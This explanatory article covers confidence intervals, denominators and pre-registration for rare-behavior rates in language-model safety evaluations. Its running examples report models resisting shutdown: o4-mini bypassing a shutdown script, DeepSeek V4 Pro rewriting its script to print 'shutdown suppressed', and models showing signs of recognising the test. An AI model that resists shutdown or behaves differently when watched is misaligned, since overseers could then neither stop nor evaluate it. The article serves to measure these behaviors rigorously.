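# Statistical reporting of rare-behavior rates in language-model safety experiments

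## What a measured rate is and why it varies

Safety researchers study language models partly by staging situations and counting how often a model does something unwanted, such as disabling a shutdown script or deceiving a user. A run is one complete pass by a model through such a situation. A scorer, which may be a program, a person or another language model, marks the run 1 if the behavior occurred and 0 if it did not. The average of these marks is the observed rate. Researchers use it to estimate the true rate, which is the share of runs that would show the behavior if they could repeat the runs without limit under one condition (the same model, prompt and settings).

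The observed rate varies between batches of runs even under the same condition. This variation is small relative to the rate when a behavior occurs in half of all runs, but it can be as large as the rate when the behavior occurs in only a few percent. Other sciences have long had methods for this problem, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, wrote that the literature on language-model evaluations had largely ignored them. According to *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, researchers' evaluation software still often treats a language model as if it always gave the same output for the same input.

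### A shutdown test on o4-mini

In December 2025, a participant in a one-week research sprint held by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, repeated a shutdown experiment by Palisade Research. Palisade had reported that several leading models sometimes bypass a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. The replication used Palisade's public code and tested only OpenAI's o4-mini.

The model works at a command line in an isolated environment. Its task is to solve a short series of arithmetic problems, fetching each one with a command, and submit all the answers at the end. After a few problems, the model receives a warning that the machine will shut down at the next request, and a shutdown script then runs. The model can finish the task only by interfering with the script, for example by editing it or changing its permissions. The system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation,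 contains a notice that a shutdown message might arrive and a request to allow the shutdown even if the task is incomplete.

A program scored each run by looking for a file that appears only if the model has interfered with the shutdown. If the file was there, the program marked the run 1.

Under these instructions, o4-mini bypassed the shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs. BlueDot reports that Palisade measured 23.4% over 1,000 runs with the same model and condition. The participant then rewrote the prompts to state that shutdown took priority over everything else, and saw no bypasses in another 100 runs.

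The rewritten prompts followed Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, which investigated a closely similar environment. There, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply in 16% of 1,000 runs when a message told it in advance to accept a shutdown. When the message made clear that this instruction took priority over the arithmetic, the model failed in none of 1,000 runs. With the same wording, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini had no failures in 500 runs. Google DeepMind concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the resistance better than a drive for self-preservation, but added that more runs might still turn up some cases. Its 16% and BlueDot's 15% measure different things, because Google DeepMind counted any action other than immediately requesting the next problem as a failure. A model that read the shutdown script and then complied would fail Google DeepMind's test but pass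 BlueDot's.

### Why repeated runs of one prompt differ

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. Software then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature. A higher temperature spreads probability more evenly over the tokens, and a lower one concentrates it on the top-scoring token. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. The model then computes new scores for the next token.

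*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a toy customer-service agent that chooses among four next tokens, each representing an action, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At temperature 1, the agent looks up the order with probability 63.7%, escalates the case with 20.2%, asks for clarification with 14.2% and denies the request with 1.9%. The runs that end in denial differ from the others only in the random draw. The denial rate falls to 0.1% at temperature 0.5 and rises to 7.9% at temperature 2.

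In a real agent, a bad outcome rarely depends on one token, but small differences between runs grow. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software tasks in twelve configurations, for a total of 60,000 runs. Repeated runs of a task typically diverged within the first 1% of their length. In one pair, the model produced the same 93 tokens of reasoning in both runs, then continued with "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched a single file and produced a faulty patch, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

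Both of those runs used temperature 0, at which the software always takes the most probable token. Rounding errors, hardware and the way a server groups requests still shift the computed scores slightly, so the output varies even though it should in theory repeat exactly. Hydari and Iqbal also identify sources of variation outside the language model, such as a changed webpage or a tool that times out. Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random draws, removes none of these sources.

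The resulting variation is large. In the experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, the share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical runs. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), differences between repeated runs of the same configuration accounted for 53.9% of the variance in agents' scores, more than all the differences between configurations combined. Both studies measured skill rather than misbehavior, but shutdown tests run the same kind of system.

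Lowering the temperature removes part of the noise, but it also changes the behavior being measured, so Miller advises against it unless the low temperature is itself the object of study. One of the coding agents solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. Rare behaviors can disappear entirely. At temperature 0 the toy agent would always look up the order, so a test would find no denials, even though the system produces them in 1.9% of cases at its normal setting.

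### The binomial model and the standard error

The usual starting point is to treat runs like tosses of a biased coin. This binomial model makes two assumptions: every run has the same probability p of showing the behavior, and runs are independent, so that the outcome of one carries no information about the outcome of another. The probability of exactly k occurrences in n runs is then

P(k) = [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

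BlueDot's first 100 runs fit these assumptions reasonably well, since they share one language model, one prompt and one environment. The 15% therefore describes only that prompt, and rewriting the prompt brought the rate down to 0 in 100. The assumptions fail more easily in other experiments, because a provider may update a model halfway through a study and runs that share a scenario tend to have similar outcomes. Buran and Čadek note in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations often vary more than the binomial model predicts, especially with agents.

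The standard error measures how far an observed rate typically falls from the true one. It follows from the model in two steps. A single mark of 0 or 1 has variance p(1 − p). The variances of independent runs add, so the total count has variance np(1 − p), and dividing the count by n to get a rate divides the variance by n². The square root of what remains is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Since p is unknown, the observed rate takes its place in the formula. BlueDot's baseline then has a standard error of √(0.15 × 0.85 / 100) = 0.036, or 3.6 percentage points. Palisade's rate of 23.4% in 1,000 runs has a standard error of 1.3 points. Because the standard error is proportional to 1/√n, halving it takes four times as many runs.

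The substitution fails when the measured rate is zero, because the formula then gives a standard error of 0. BlueDot lists this value for its clarified prompt. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this wrongly suggests certainty.

### Why low rates are hard

If the true rate is 3% and a study has 100 runs, the expected count is 3, but the binomial formula gives exactly 3 only 23% of the time. About 5% of such studies would have no occurrences, and 99% would have between 0 and 7. Nearly one in five would yield a rate of 1% or less, and nearly one in five a rate of 5% or more. Two careful teams could therefore publish rates that differ by a factor of five for the same language model and the same prompt.

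The standard error here is 1.7 percentage points. That is less than the 3.6 points at a rate of 15%, and a reader who looks only at the absolute figure may think the lower rate the better measured one. Relative to the rate, the error is much larger:

| True rate | Expected occurrences in 100 runs | Standard error (points) | Standard error as a share of the rate | Runs needed to bring that share to one tenth |
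|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 5.0 | 10% | 100 |
| 15% | 15 | 3.6 | 24% | 567 |
| 3% | 3 | 1.7 | 57% | 3,233 |
| 1% | 1 | 1.0 | 99% | 9,900 |

For a low rate, the share in the fourth column is close to 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of occurrences. Relative precision therefore depends much more on how many times the behavior occurs than on how many runs the team made. Four occurrences in a thousand runs give about the same relative precision as four in a hundred.

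The same arithmetic applies to BlueDot's result of 0 in 100. If the true rate were still 15% with the clarified prompt, the chance of seeing no resistance in 100 runs would be less than one in ten million, so the prompt clearly made a difference. But if the true rate were 1%, 100 runs would still show no resistance 37% of the time. So 100 runs are too few to support BlueDot's statement that the new prompt "fully eliminates" resistance.

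### What a confidence interval means

A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. The simplest 95% interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This works because the binomial distribution is roughly normal when there are many occurrences, and 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. For BlueDot's baseline, the interval is 15% ± 7 points, or 8% to 22%. For 3 occurrences in 100 runs, the same formula gives −0.3% to 6.3%. A rate cannot be negative, so low rates need other interval methods.

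The 95% describes the method over many uses. If a thousand teams each ran the BlueDot baseline and computed a 95% interval by a sound method, about 950 of the intervals would contain the true rate. This does not mean that o4-mini's true rate has a 95% chance of lying between 8% and 22%, because any single interval either contains the true rate or does not. A claim like that requires a Bayesian credible interval, which starts from an explicit assumption about how plausible each rate was before the data came in.

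Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, calculate that when two studies have equal standard errors, the 95% interval from the first contains the estimate from the second only 83% of the time, because both estimates carry error. It is therefore a mistake to expect 95% of future estimates to fall inside the interval. They also warn against judging a difference by whether two intervals overlap. Palisade's published interval, 20.9% to 26.1%, overlaps BlueDot's slightly, and BlueDot calls the gap between the two rates "not unexpected" with so few runs. Judging whether chance can plausibly explain the gap requires a test of the difference itself.

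These misreadings are common among professionals. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants. In one study, Hoekstra and colleagues showed 562 Dutch students and researchers six false statements about a confidence interval, and about 2% recognized all six as false. Experience made almost no difference. Other researchers have criticized that questionnaire, but studies with different questions also found high error rates.

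### Null hypotheses and p-values

A null hypothesis is a specific claim that a researcher sets out to test, usually that there is no difference. Suppose a very large number of earlier runs established that one model's rate is 3%, and its successor shows the behavior in 8 of 100 runs. The null hypothesis is that the successor's true rate is also 3%. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation are correct. At a true rate of 3%, 8 or more occurrences in 100 runs would happen 1.1% of the time, so p = 0.011 in a test that looks only for an increase. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is 0.05 or lower.

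The 1.1% was calculated by assuming that the successor's rate is still 3%, so it is not the probability that this assumption is true. Lytsy and colleagues describe a survey that asked whether a significant result proves a hypothesis and whether it gives the probability that the hypothesis is true. Only 12.5% of the statisticians and epidemiologists surveyed answered both questions correctly.

A large p-value is just as easy to misread. If the successor had shown the behavior in 5 of 100 runs, p would be 0.18, but that would not show that the rate was unchanged. A true rate of 8%, nearly triple the original, would produce 5 or fewer occurrences in 18% of studies, so the data would be about as compatible with that rate as with no change. A confidence interval shows this uncertainty, which "not significant" alone does not. In a study of Australian students that Lytsy and colleagues cite, 39%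 read a non-significant result as "no effect" when they saw it as a significance test, compared with 13% when they saw a confidence interval.

Greenland and colleagues stress that a p-value tests all of its assumptions together. A small p-value may mean that the null hypothesis is false, that the runs were not independent, or that someone chose to present the result because it was striking. Suppose a team tries ten prompts, each with a true rate of 3%, and makes 100 runs with each. The chance that at least one prompt reaches 8 occurrences is about 10%. If the team then reports only that prompt, with p = 0.011, it misleads readers even though its arithmetic is correct.

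## Defining the rate before the runs

The sentence "the model disabled the shutdown script in 4% of cases" can describe several quantities. A case could be a run, a prompt or a scenario (one test situation with its own task, environment and story), and the team may have left some cases out. The target rate is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, and its definition specifies which model, prompts and runs it covers. Researchers should define this rate before they see any results, because afterwards they may unintentionally choose the definition that gives the most striking number.

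### Four rates from one table

Suppose a team tests one model in five scenarios. In each, a shutdown warning interrupts a different job. The team writes two wordings of the prompt per scenario and makes 50 runs with each wording, 500 in all. This invented table gives the number of runs in which the model disabled the shutdown script:

| Scenario | Wording A (50 runs) | Wording B (50 runs) | Both (100 runs) |
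|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| File backup | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Log analysis | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Travel booking | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Code review | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The team could truthfully report any of four rates:

- The rate on one exact prompt, such as wording A of the arithmetic scenario, is 1/50 = 2%.
- The average over the scenarios is (3% + 0% + 15% + 0% + 2%) / 5 = 4%.
- The rate on the worst prompt found, wording B of log analysis, is 12/50 = 24%.
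- The share of scenarios that ever produced the behavior is 3/5 = 60%.

A company that will deploy the model with one fixed prompt needs the rate on that prompt. The average rate across prompts is useful for comparing two models on the same scenarios. The rate on the worst prompt matters most when an attacker can choose the wording or a single failure would be serious. However, the highest of ten observed rates is usually high partly by luck.

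The share of scenarios measures how widely the behavior occurs, and it rises with the number of runs. If the true rates equaled those in the table, studies would find the behavior in an average of 56% of scenarios with 100 runs per scenario, but only 25% with 10. The share therefore means little without the number of runs per scenario.

An average across prompts can also be far from the rate under any one of them. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) covers an evaluation of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 by Fangcun AI, a Chinese AI-safety group. The model disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, but in 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown. The average of the two rates is 20.5%. A team that publishes an average should therefore publish the rate for each prompt next to it.

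### What counts as an occurrence

The numerator needs a rule that someone outside the team could apply, because teams differ in what they count, as BlueDot and Google DeepMind did. For the invented study, the rule would have to say whether a failed attempt counts, such as trying to change the script's permissions and getting an error, and whether an edit counts if the model then restores the script. It makes sense to count attempts when studying what the model tends to do, and successes when studying whether the machine stays on.

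Rules about observable actions are easier to apply than rules about purpose. A program can check whether the script changed, but scorers have to judge whether the model changed it "to avoid shutdown," and they will sometimes be wrong.

The rule must also state how many tries the model gets. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of showing the behavior in each run, and a team runs each scenario five times, counting the scenario if the behavior appears at least once. The expected share of scenarios counted is then 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%. Someone who reads 41% as the rate per run will think the behavior is about four times as common as it is.

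### Which runs belong in the denominator

Suppose a team starts 100 runs of one scenario. Ten crash, and in 15 the model refuses the task at the start. In another 35, the model finishes or gives up before the shutdown warning appears. The remaining 40 reach the decision point, where the model can either allow the shutdown or interfere. In 4 of those 40, it disables the script.

| Runs in the denominator | Calculation | Rate |
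|---|---|---|
| All runs started | 4/100 | 4.0% |
| All except crashes | 4/90 | 4.4% |
| All except crashes and refusals | 4/75 | 5.3% |
| Only runs that reached the decision point | 4/40 | 10.0% |

The top and bottom rows are related because the rate over all runs equals the share of runs that reach the decision point times the rate among those runs, here 40% × 10% = 4%.

The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison. Suppose a second model reaches the decision point in 80 of 100 runs and disables the script in 6. Its rate is higher than the first model's over all runs (6% against 4%) but lower among runs that reached the decision point (7.5% against 10%). Someone deciding which model to give this job should use the rate over all runs, since that is how often starting the job ends in interference. Someone studying how models respond to a shutdown warning will want the rate among runs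 that reached the decision point. That comparison can mislead, however, because each model's own behavior determines which of its runs get that far. If one model gets there only when the task goes smoothly, the two sets of runs differ in how the task went as well as in which model ran it.

Refusals raise a similar problem. If a model refuses every task, its rate is 0% over all runs but undefined over runs that reach the decision point, because there are none. The 0% is accurate, but it doesn't show what the model would do with a shutdown script.

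Excluding crashed runs is harmless only if the crashes are unrelated to the behavior. A network failure is probably unrelated, but a crash that follows an edit to a system file may be an instance of the behavior, and excluding it would remove a run the study is meant to count. When the cause is unclear, the team can calculate the lowest and highest possible rates. If the model interfered in none of the ten crashed runs, the rate is 4/100 = 4%, and if it interfered in all of them, the rate is 14/100 = 14%. Replacing crashed runs with new ones until 100 are complete has the same problem, because the crashed runs are still excluded and readers can no longer tell from the denominator.

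The simplest safeguard is to publish the count at every stage, so that readers can calculate whichever rate they need. For example, a report might state that 100 runs started, 90 did not crash, 75 attempted the task, 40 reached the decision point, and 4 showed the behavior.

### How much each scenario counts

An average over scenarios is a weighted sum,

target rate = Σ w_s × p_s

where p_s is the rate in scenario s and the weights w_s add up to 1. The 4% in the first table gives each of the five scenarios a weight of one fifth. Pooling all runs and dividing occurrences by runs gives the same answer there, but only because every scenario has 100 runs.

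Suppose the team finds log analysis interesting and makes 400 more runs of it, again split evenly between the wordings, with the rate still at 15%. The pooled rate more than doubles to (3 + 0 + 75 + 0 + 2) / 900 = 8.9%, although the model's behavior hasn't changed. The equally weighted average is still 4%.

An equally weighted average also depends on which scenarios the team happened to write. If the team added a near-copy of log analysis with the same 15% rate, the average would rise to 35/6 = 5.8%. Weighting by expected use avoids this problem if the team knows how people will use the model. If file backup and travel booking each made up 40% of use, arithmetic 10%, code review 8% and log analysis 2%, the rate would be 0.10 × 3% + 0.08 × 2% + 0.02 × 15% = 0.76%. For most safety tests, nobody has these usage figures, so equal weights are a reasonable default as long as the team describes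 the result as an average over its own scenarios and not as a rate in ordinary use.

### Model version and settings

The definition of a target rate also includes the exact model version and its setup, such as the temperature, system prompt, available tools and any limit on steps or time. A short time limit can lower the rate by ending runs before the shutdown warning appears.

When a provider releases model versions in quick succession, readers need to know which version each run used. According to AsiaOne, Fangcun tested through DeepSeek's public interface between October 4 and 25, 2026, while V4.1 Flash-1017 came out on October 17. Fangcun also compared the model with earlier versions, which may explain the early start, but the date range alone does not show which runs used which model.

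### Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In November 2026, a widely reported safety figure raised most of these questions at once. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) evaluated the August version of DeepSeek's flagship model. DeepSeek commissioned the work, but Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organization, designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results. According to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), the assessment is 84 pages long and includes 36 evaluations.

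One of them tested resistance to shutdown. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) describes an environment containing a script that would switch the model off once a task was done. In one instance, the model rewrote the script to print "shutdown suppressed" and kept working. Concordia AI states in its public summary that the model rewrote shutdown scripts "in 40 percent of relevant cases" without guardrails (safety controls added around a model) and in 12 percent with them.

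The summary contains neither the number of cases nor a definition of "relevant." News reports describe the denominator differently. Faisal uses both "relevant runs" and "relevant test cases," while the headline has "40% of Safety Tests." A Taiwanese report by 范 (2026), *DeepSeek無護欄 4成改寫關機腳本*, gives 40% of the shutdown-resistance test cases, with no mention of relevance. These could all be the same quantity. But if the relevant runs were those in which the model reached the decision point, and there were only 50 of them among 500 runs, 40% of relevant runs would be 20 runs, or 4% of all runs.

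The number of cases matters too. The table below shows 95% intervals for the two percentages, assuming 10, 50 or 500 independent cases in each condition. The intervals use the Wilson method, which the next section explains.

| Cases per condition | Rewrites without guardrails | 95% interval | Rewrites with guardrails | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 17% to 69% | 1 (10%, the closest possible to 12%) | 2% to 40% |
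| 50 | 20 | 28% to 54% | 6 | 6% to 24% |
| 500 | 200 | 36% to 44% | 60 | 9% to 15% |

With 10 cases in each condition, a result of 4 against 1 could easily arise by chance even if the guardrails did nothing. With 50, a result of 20 against 6 would be very unlikely. The study can't have had 10 cases in each condition, because no whole number of cases out of 10 makes 12%. If both conditions had the same number of cases and the figures are simple shares rounded to whole percentages, each had at least 25 cases. At that minimum, there would have been 10 rewrites in one condition and 3 in the other.

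Running more cases would not show what the guardrails did. In an invented example with 100 runs per condition, every run without guardrails reaches the shutdown script, and the model rewrites it in 40. With guardrails, 70 runs stop before they reach the script, and the model rewrites it in 12 of the other 30. The rate over all runs falls from 40% to 12%, but the rate among runs that reach the script stays at 40% (12/30). The guardrails in this example prevent many rewrites without changing what the model does when it reaches the script. Whether Concordia AI's 12% could reflect a similar effect depends on how it defined a relevant case.

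Concordia AI also warns that the model often showed signs of recognizing the shutdown test as a test, and advises caution in interpreting the result. Faisal reports such signs in 80% of runs without guardrails. The rewrite rate in the other runs can't be calculated from the published percentages. If 80 of 100 runs showed such signs and 40 of 100 had a rewrite, the 20 runs without signs could contain anywhere from 0 to 20 rewrites, a rate of 0% to 100%.

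Both headline rates can still be useful because they apply to different users. DeepSeek publishes the model's weights, so anyone can run it without guardrails, and the 40% rate is more relevant to those who do. The 12% rate is more relevant to customers whose access includes the guardrails. Neither rate measures how often the model would resist being switched off in everyday tasks.

### Writing the plan down in advance

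Four denominators, two rules for counting attempts and two ways of weighting scenarios give 16 possible rates from the same runs. A team that chooses among them after seeing the results can often find one that supports its expectations, and readers cannot tell that it chose this way.

A dated plan, written before the main runs, prevents this. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, took a step in this direction when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks beforehand and so "did not select benchmarks on the basis of results." A study of rare behavior should commit to its denominators and exclusions as well. For the invented shutdown study, the plan could be this short:

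- **Target rate:** the share of runs in which the named model version, at temperature 1 and without added guardrails, changes, deletes or disables the shutdown script. Failed attempts do not count. The average gives equal weight to the five scenarios and, within each, to the two wordings.
- **Exclusions:** only runs that crash before the model produces any output. The team replaces them and publishes their number. Later crashes stay in and count as occurrences if the script had changed. Refusals and runs that end before the warning count as 0.
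- **Main comparison:** the target rate with and without an added sentence that tells the model to allow shutdown.
- **Secondary result:** the rate among runs that reached the warning.
- **Number of runs:** 50 per prompt in each condition, with no extra runs after a look at the results unless the plan contains a rule for them.

A few pilot runs help the team write such a plan by showing how runs crash and how often the model reaches the warning. The team should leave these runs out of the final rate because it used their outcomes to choose the rules. It can then store the plan somewhere that records the date, such as a public code repository.

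Plans sometimes have to change, for example when a provider replaces the model halfway through the runs. The team should then report what changed, when, and whether it had already seen results. If it adopts a new exclusion rule, it should report the rate under both the old and new rules.

Anything the team notices only after looking at the data is exploratory. In the first table, the 24% for wording B of log analysis is exploratory unless the plan named that prompt. It may well be the study's most important finding, since it points to a situation where the behavior is common. The label belongs in the same sentence as the number, as in "In an exploratory analysis, the highest rate among the ten prompts was 12 of 50 runs (24%)." To get a firm estimate, the team can name that prompt as the target of a new study, make new runs with it and report their rate without including the original 50.

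## Putting a confidence interval on a rate of a few percent

Suppose a team has fixed its target rate, made 100 independent runs with one prompt, and found that the model disabled the shutdown script in 3 of them. The observed rate is 3%, and the simplest 95% interval starts below zero. Other methods avoid this, but they give different answers when the count is low:

| Method | 95% interval for 3 occurrences in 100 runs |
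|---|---|
| Wald | −0.3% to 6.3% |
| Wilson | 1.0% to 8.5% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.6% to 8.5% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0.9% to 7.8% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 1.1% to 8.4% |

In the formulas below, k is the number of occurrences, n is the number of runs, p̂ = k/n is the observed rate, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

### The Wald interval

Statisticians call the simplest method, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, the Wald interval:

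p̂ ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

For 3 in 100, this is 3% ± 1.96 × 1.71 points, or −0.3% to 6.3%.

The formula applies the same standard error to every possible true rate, but 1.71 points is correct only if the true rate is 3%. If the true rate were 7%, the standard error would be 2.55 points, and 7% of studies would find 3 or fewer occurrences. The Wald interval excludes a true rate of 7% even though such a result would not be very surprising. It also includes 0%, which the three occurrences rule out. Cutting the interval off at zero removes the impossible negative rates but leaves the upper limit too low.

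### The Wilson interval

In 1927 Edwin Wilson proposed giving each possible true rate its own standard error. The Wilson interval contains every rate p that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ z × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the limits of the interval:

(k + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± [z√n / (n + z²)] × √(p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n))

For 3 in 100, the midpoint is (3 + 1.92) / (100 + 3.84) = 4.74% and the half-width is 3.71 percentage points, so the interval is 1.0% to 8.5%. As a check, a true rate of 8.45% gives a standard error of 2.78 points, and the observed 3% is 1.96 standard errors below that rate.

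The midpoint is higher than the observed rate because the formula in effect adds almost four runs to the data, half of them with the behavior. The Agresti–Coull interval uses this idea as a shortcut for hand calculation, adding two occurrences and two non-occurrences before applying the Wald formula. With these additions, the data become five occurrences in 104 runs, and the interval is 0.7% to 8.9%.

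The Wilson interval relies on a normal approximation and is least accurate when the true rate is very low. With 100 runs, a single occurrence gives a lower limit of 0.18%. If the true rate is just below that, the interval lies entirely above the true rate in every study with at least one occurrence, which is 16% of studies.

### The Clopper–Pearson interval

The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval uses binomial probabilities directly. If a study observes k occurrences, the lower limit is the true rate at which k or more would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer would have a probability of 2.5%. For 3 occurrences in 100 runs, the limits are 0.62% and 8.5%, because 2.5% of studies that size would find 3 or more occurrences if the true rate were 0.62%, and 2.5% would find 3 or fewer if it were 8.5%.

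Software finds these limits with the beta distribution, a family of probability distributions on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters that set their shape:

lower limit = 2.5th percentile of Beta(k, n − k + 1)

upper limit = 97.5th percentile of Beta(k + 1, n − k)

If the runs are independent and share one true rate, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval contains that rate in at least 95% of studies, whatever the rate and the number of runs. This guarantee makes the interval wider. When 3 of 100 runs show the behavior, it spans 7.9 percentage points, compared with 7.4 for the Wilson interval. At low rates, the Clopper–Pearson interval often contains the true rate in 98% or 99% of studies.

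### Bayesian intervals

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each true rate was before the runs. With a Beta(a, b) prior, the updated distribution, or posterior, is simply

Beta(k + a, n − k + b)

The 95% credible interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the posterior. A uniform prior (a = b = 1) treats all rates as equally plausible. The Jeffreys prior (a = b = ½) gives more weight to rates close to 0% and 100%. For 3 in 100, the uniform prior gives a Beta(4, 98) posterior and an interval of 1.1% to 8.4%, while the Jeffreys prior gives a Beta(3.5, 97.5) posterior and an interval of 0.9% to 7.8%.

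The usual weakness of a Bayesian interval is its prior. A uniform prior has a mean of 50%, so it pulls low estimates upward. For 3 occurrences in 100 runs, the posterior mean is 3.9% with the uniform prior and 3.5% with the Jeffreys prior. The pull is much stronger with little data. For 1 occurrence in 10 runs, the uniform prior raises the estimate from the observed 10% to 16.7%.

A prior can also carry too much information. Suppose an older version of the model disabled the script in 30 of 1,000 runs, and the team uses Beta(30, 970) as its prior for the new version. After 3 occurrences in 100 new runs, the credible interval is 2.1% to 4.1%. Nearly all of that precision comes from the old model's runs, so the interval could be far off if the update changed the model's behavior.

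Bayesian intervals are practical when runs come in batches, because the posterior from one batch can serve as the prior for the next. A team can keep a separate posterior for each prompt and use its remaining runs on the prompts whose rates are most uncertain. It should then average the per-prompt rates using the weights it fixed in advance.

### Coverage, and why it jumps

Coverage is the share of repeated studies in which a method's interval contains the true rate. It can be calculated without simulation, because 100 runs allow only 101 possible counts of the behavior, each with its own interval. The coverage at a given true rate is the total probability of the counts whose intervals contain that rate.

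Take a true rate of 1%. With probability 37%, a study of 100 runs finds no occurrences, and the Wald interval is then 0% to 0%, which misses the true rate. The Wald intervals for 1 to 5 occurrences contain 1%, and higher counts are very rare, so coverage is 63%. The Wilson intervals for 0, 1 and 2 occurrences contain 1%, but the one for 3 starts at 1.03% and just misses, which leaves coverage at 92%. The Clopper–Pearson interval for 3 starts at 0.62%, so its coverage is 98%. The same calculation gives the rest of this table:

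| Method (100 runs) | Coverage at a true rate of 1% | At 3% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 63% | 80% | 88% |
| Wilson | 92% | 97% | 97% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 98% | 92% | 93% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 92% | 97% | 97% |

The Wald interval also misses mostly on the low side. At a true rate of 3%, 19% of Wald intervals lie entirely below the true rate and only 0.3% lie entirely above it. A team that relies on Wald intervals will therefore err mostly by making the model look safer than it is. At the same true rate, every Wilson interval that misses lies entirely above it.

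A small change in the true rate can change coverage abruptly. The Wald interval for 1 occurrence in 100 runs ends at 2.95%. As the true rate rises past this point, coverage drops from 95% to 80%, because intervals from studies with one occurrence no longer contain the true rate, and these make up 15% of 100-run studies at that rate.

Brown, Cai and DasGupta showed in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (2001) that more runs do not reliably improve the Wald interval's coverage. At a true rate of 0.5%, coverage climbs slowly to 94.5% at 591 runs, then falls to 79.2% at 592. It falls because the interval for a single occurrence reaches just past 0.5% with 591 runs but stops just short of it with 592. Coverage then recovers to 94.8% at 953 runs and falls again to 85.2% at 954.

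Many textbooks permit the Wald interval when the expected number of occurrences, np, is at least 5 or 10, but np depends on the unknown true rate. Brown and colleagues calculated the minimum coverage in very large samples that satisfy the rule. With at least 5 expected occurrences, it is 87.0% for Wald and 93.6% for Wilson. With at least 10, it is 90.5% for Wald and 93.8% for Wilson.

Some oscillation in coverage is unavoidable because counts are whole numbers. *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals* (2025) compares ten methods at 9,900 combinations of true rate and sample size, with up to 100 observations. The best method at the 95% level, an adjusted Wilson interval, had coverage of at least 95% in only 75% of the combinations.

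Statisticians disagree about how much it matters if a 95% interval's coverage sometimes falls below 95%. Brown and colleagues want coverage to be close to 95% on average and call the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative." They recommend Wilson or Jeffreys for samples of up to 40, and Agresti–Coull for larger ones because it is simple. In a published comment on their paper, George Casella objected that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta argued in another comment that too little coverage is worse than too much. They favored the Blyth–Still–Casella interval, which also guarantees at least 95% coverage but is narrower than Clopper–Pearson. With 25 observations, it is also narrower on average than Wilson when the true rate is below 10%.

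For safety work, the better choice depends on what the interval is for. In a table that compares many models, an interval that is accurate on average is sensible. If a company will release a model only when the upper limit is below some threshold, a guarantee justifies half a percentage point of extra width.

### Why a plain bootstrap has the same trouble

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. The analyst draws 100 runs at random from the original 100, with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. After thousands of resamples, the middle 95% of the resampled rates forms the interval.

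With 3 occurrences in 100 runs, the number of occurrences in each resample follows a binomial distribution with a rate of 3%. Resampling therefore relies on the Wald interval's central assumption, that the spread is the same at every rate as at the observed rate. The resulting interval is 0% to 7%, and it includes 0% because nearly 5% of resamples contain none of the three occurrences.

If the behavior never occurs in the data, it never occurs in a bootstrap resample either, so the interval is 0% to 0%. With a true rate of 1% and 100 runs, this happens in 37% of studies, so coverage can't exceed 63%. Taking more resamples would not help, because they add no information beyond the original data.

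### The dispute over the central limit theorem

Miller recommends using the central limit theorem to compute error bars for language-model evaluations with "a large number of questions," but does not give a minimum. Under the theorem, the average of many independent observations approximately follows a normal distribution. When each score is 0 or 1, the resulting error bars are in effect the Wald interval. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated.

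Bowyer and colleagues object that many evaluations are too small for this. They tested several interval methods on simulated data, where the true rate is known. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0% and 100%, and for each rate generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 observations), for a total of 80,000 datasets. For each dataset, they checked whether each method's interval contained the true rate. They repeated the experiment five times with new random seeds.

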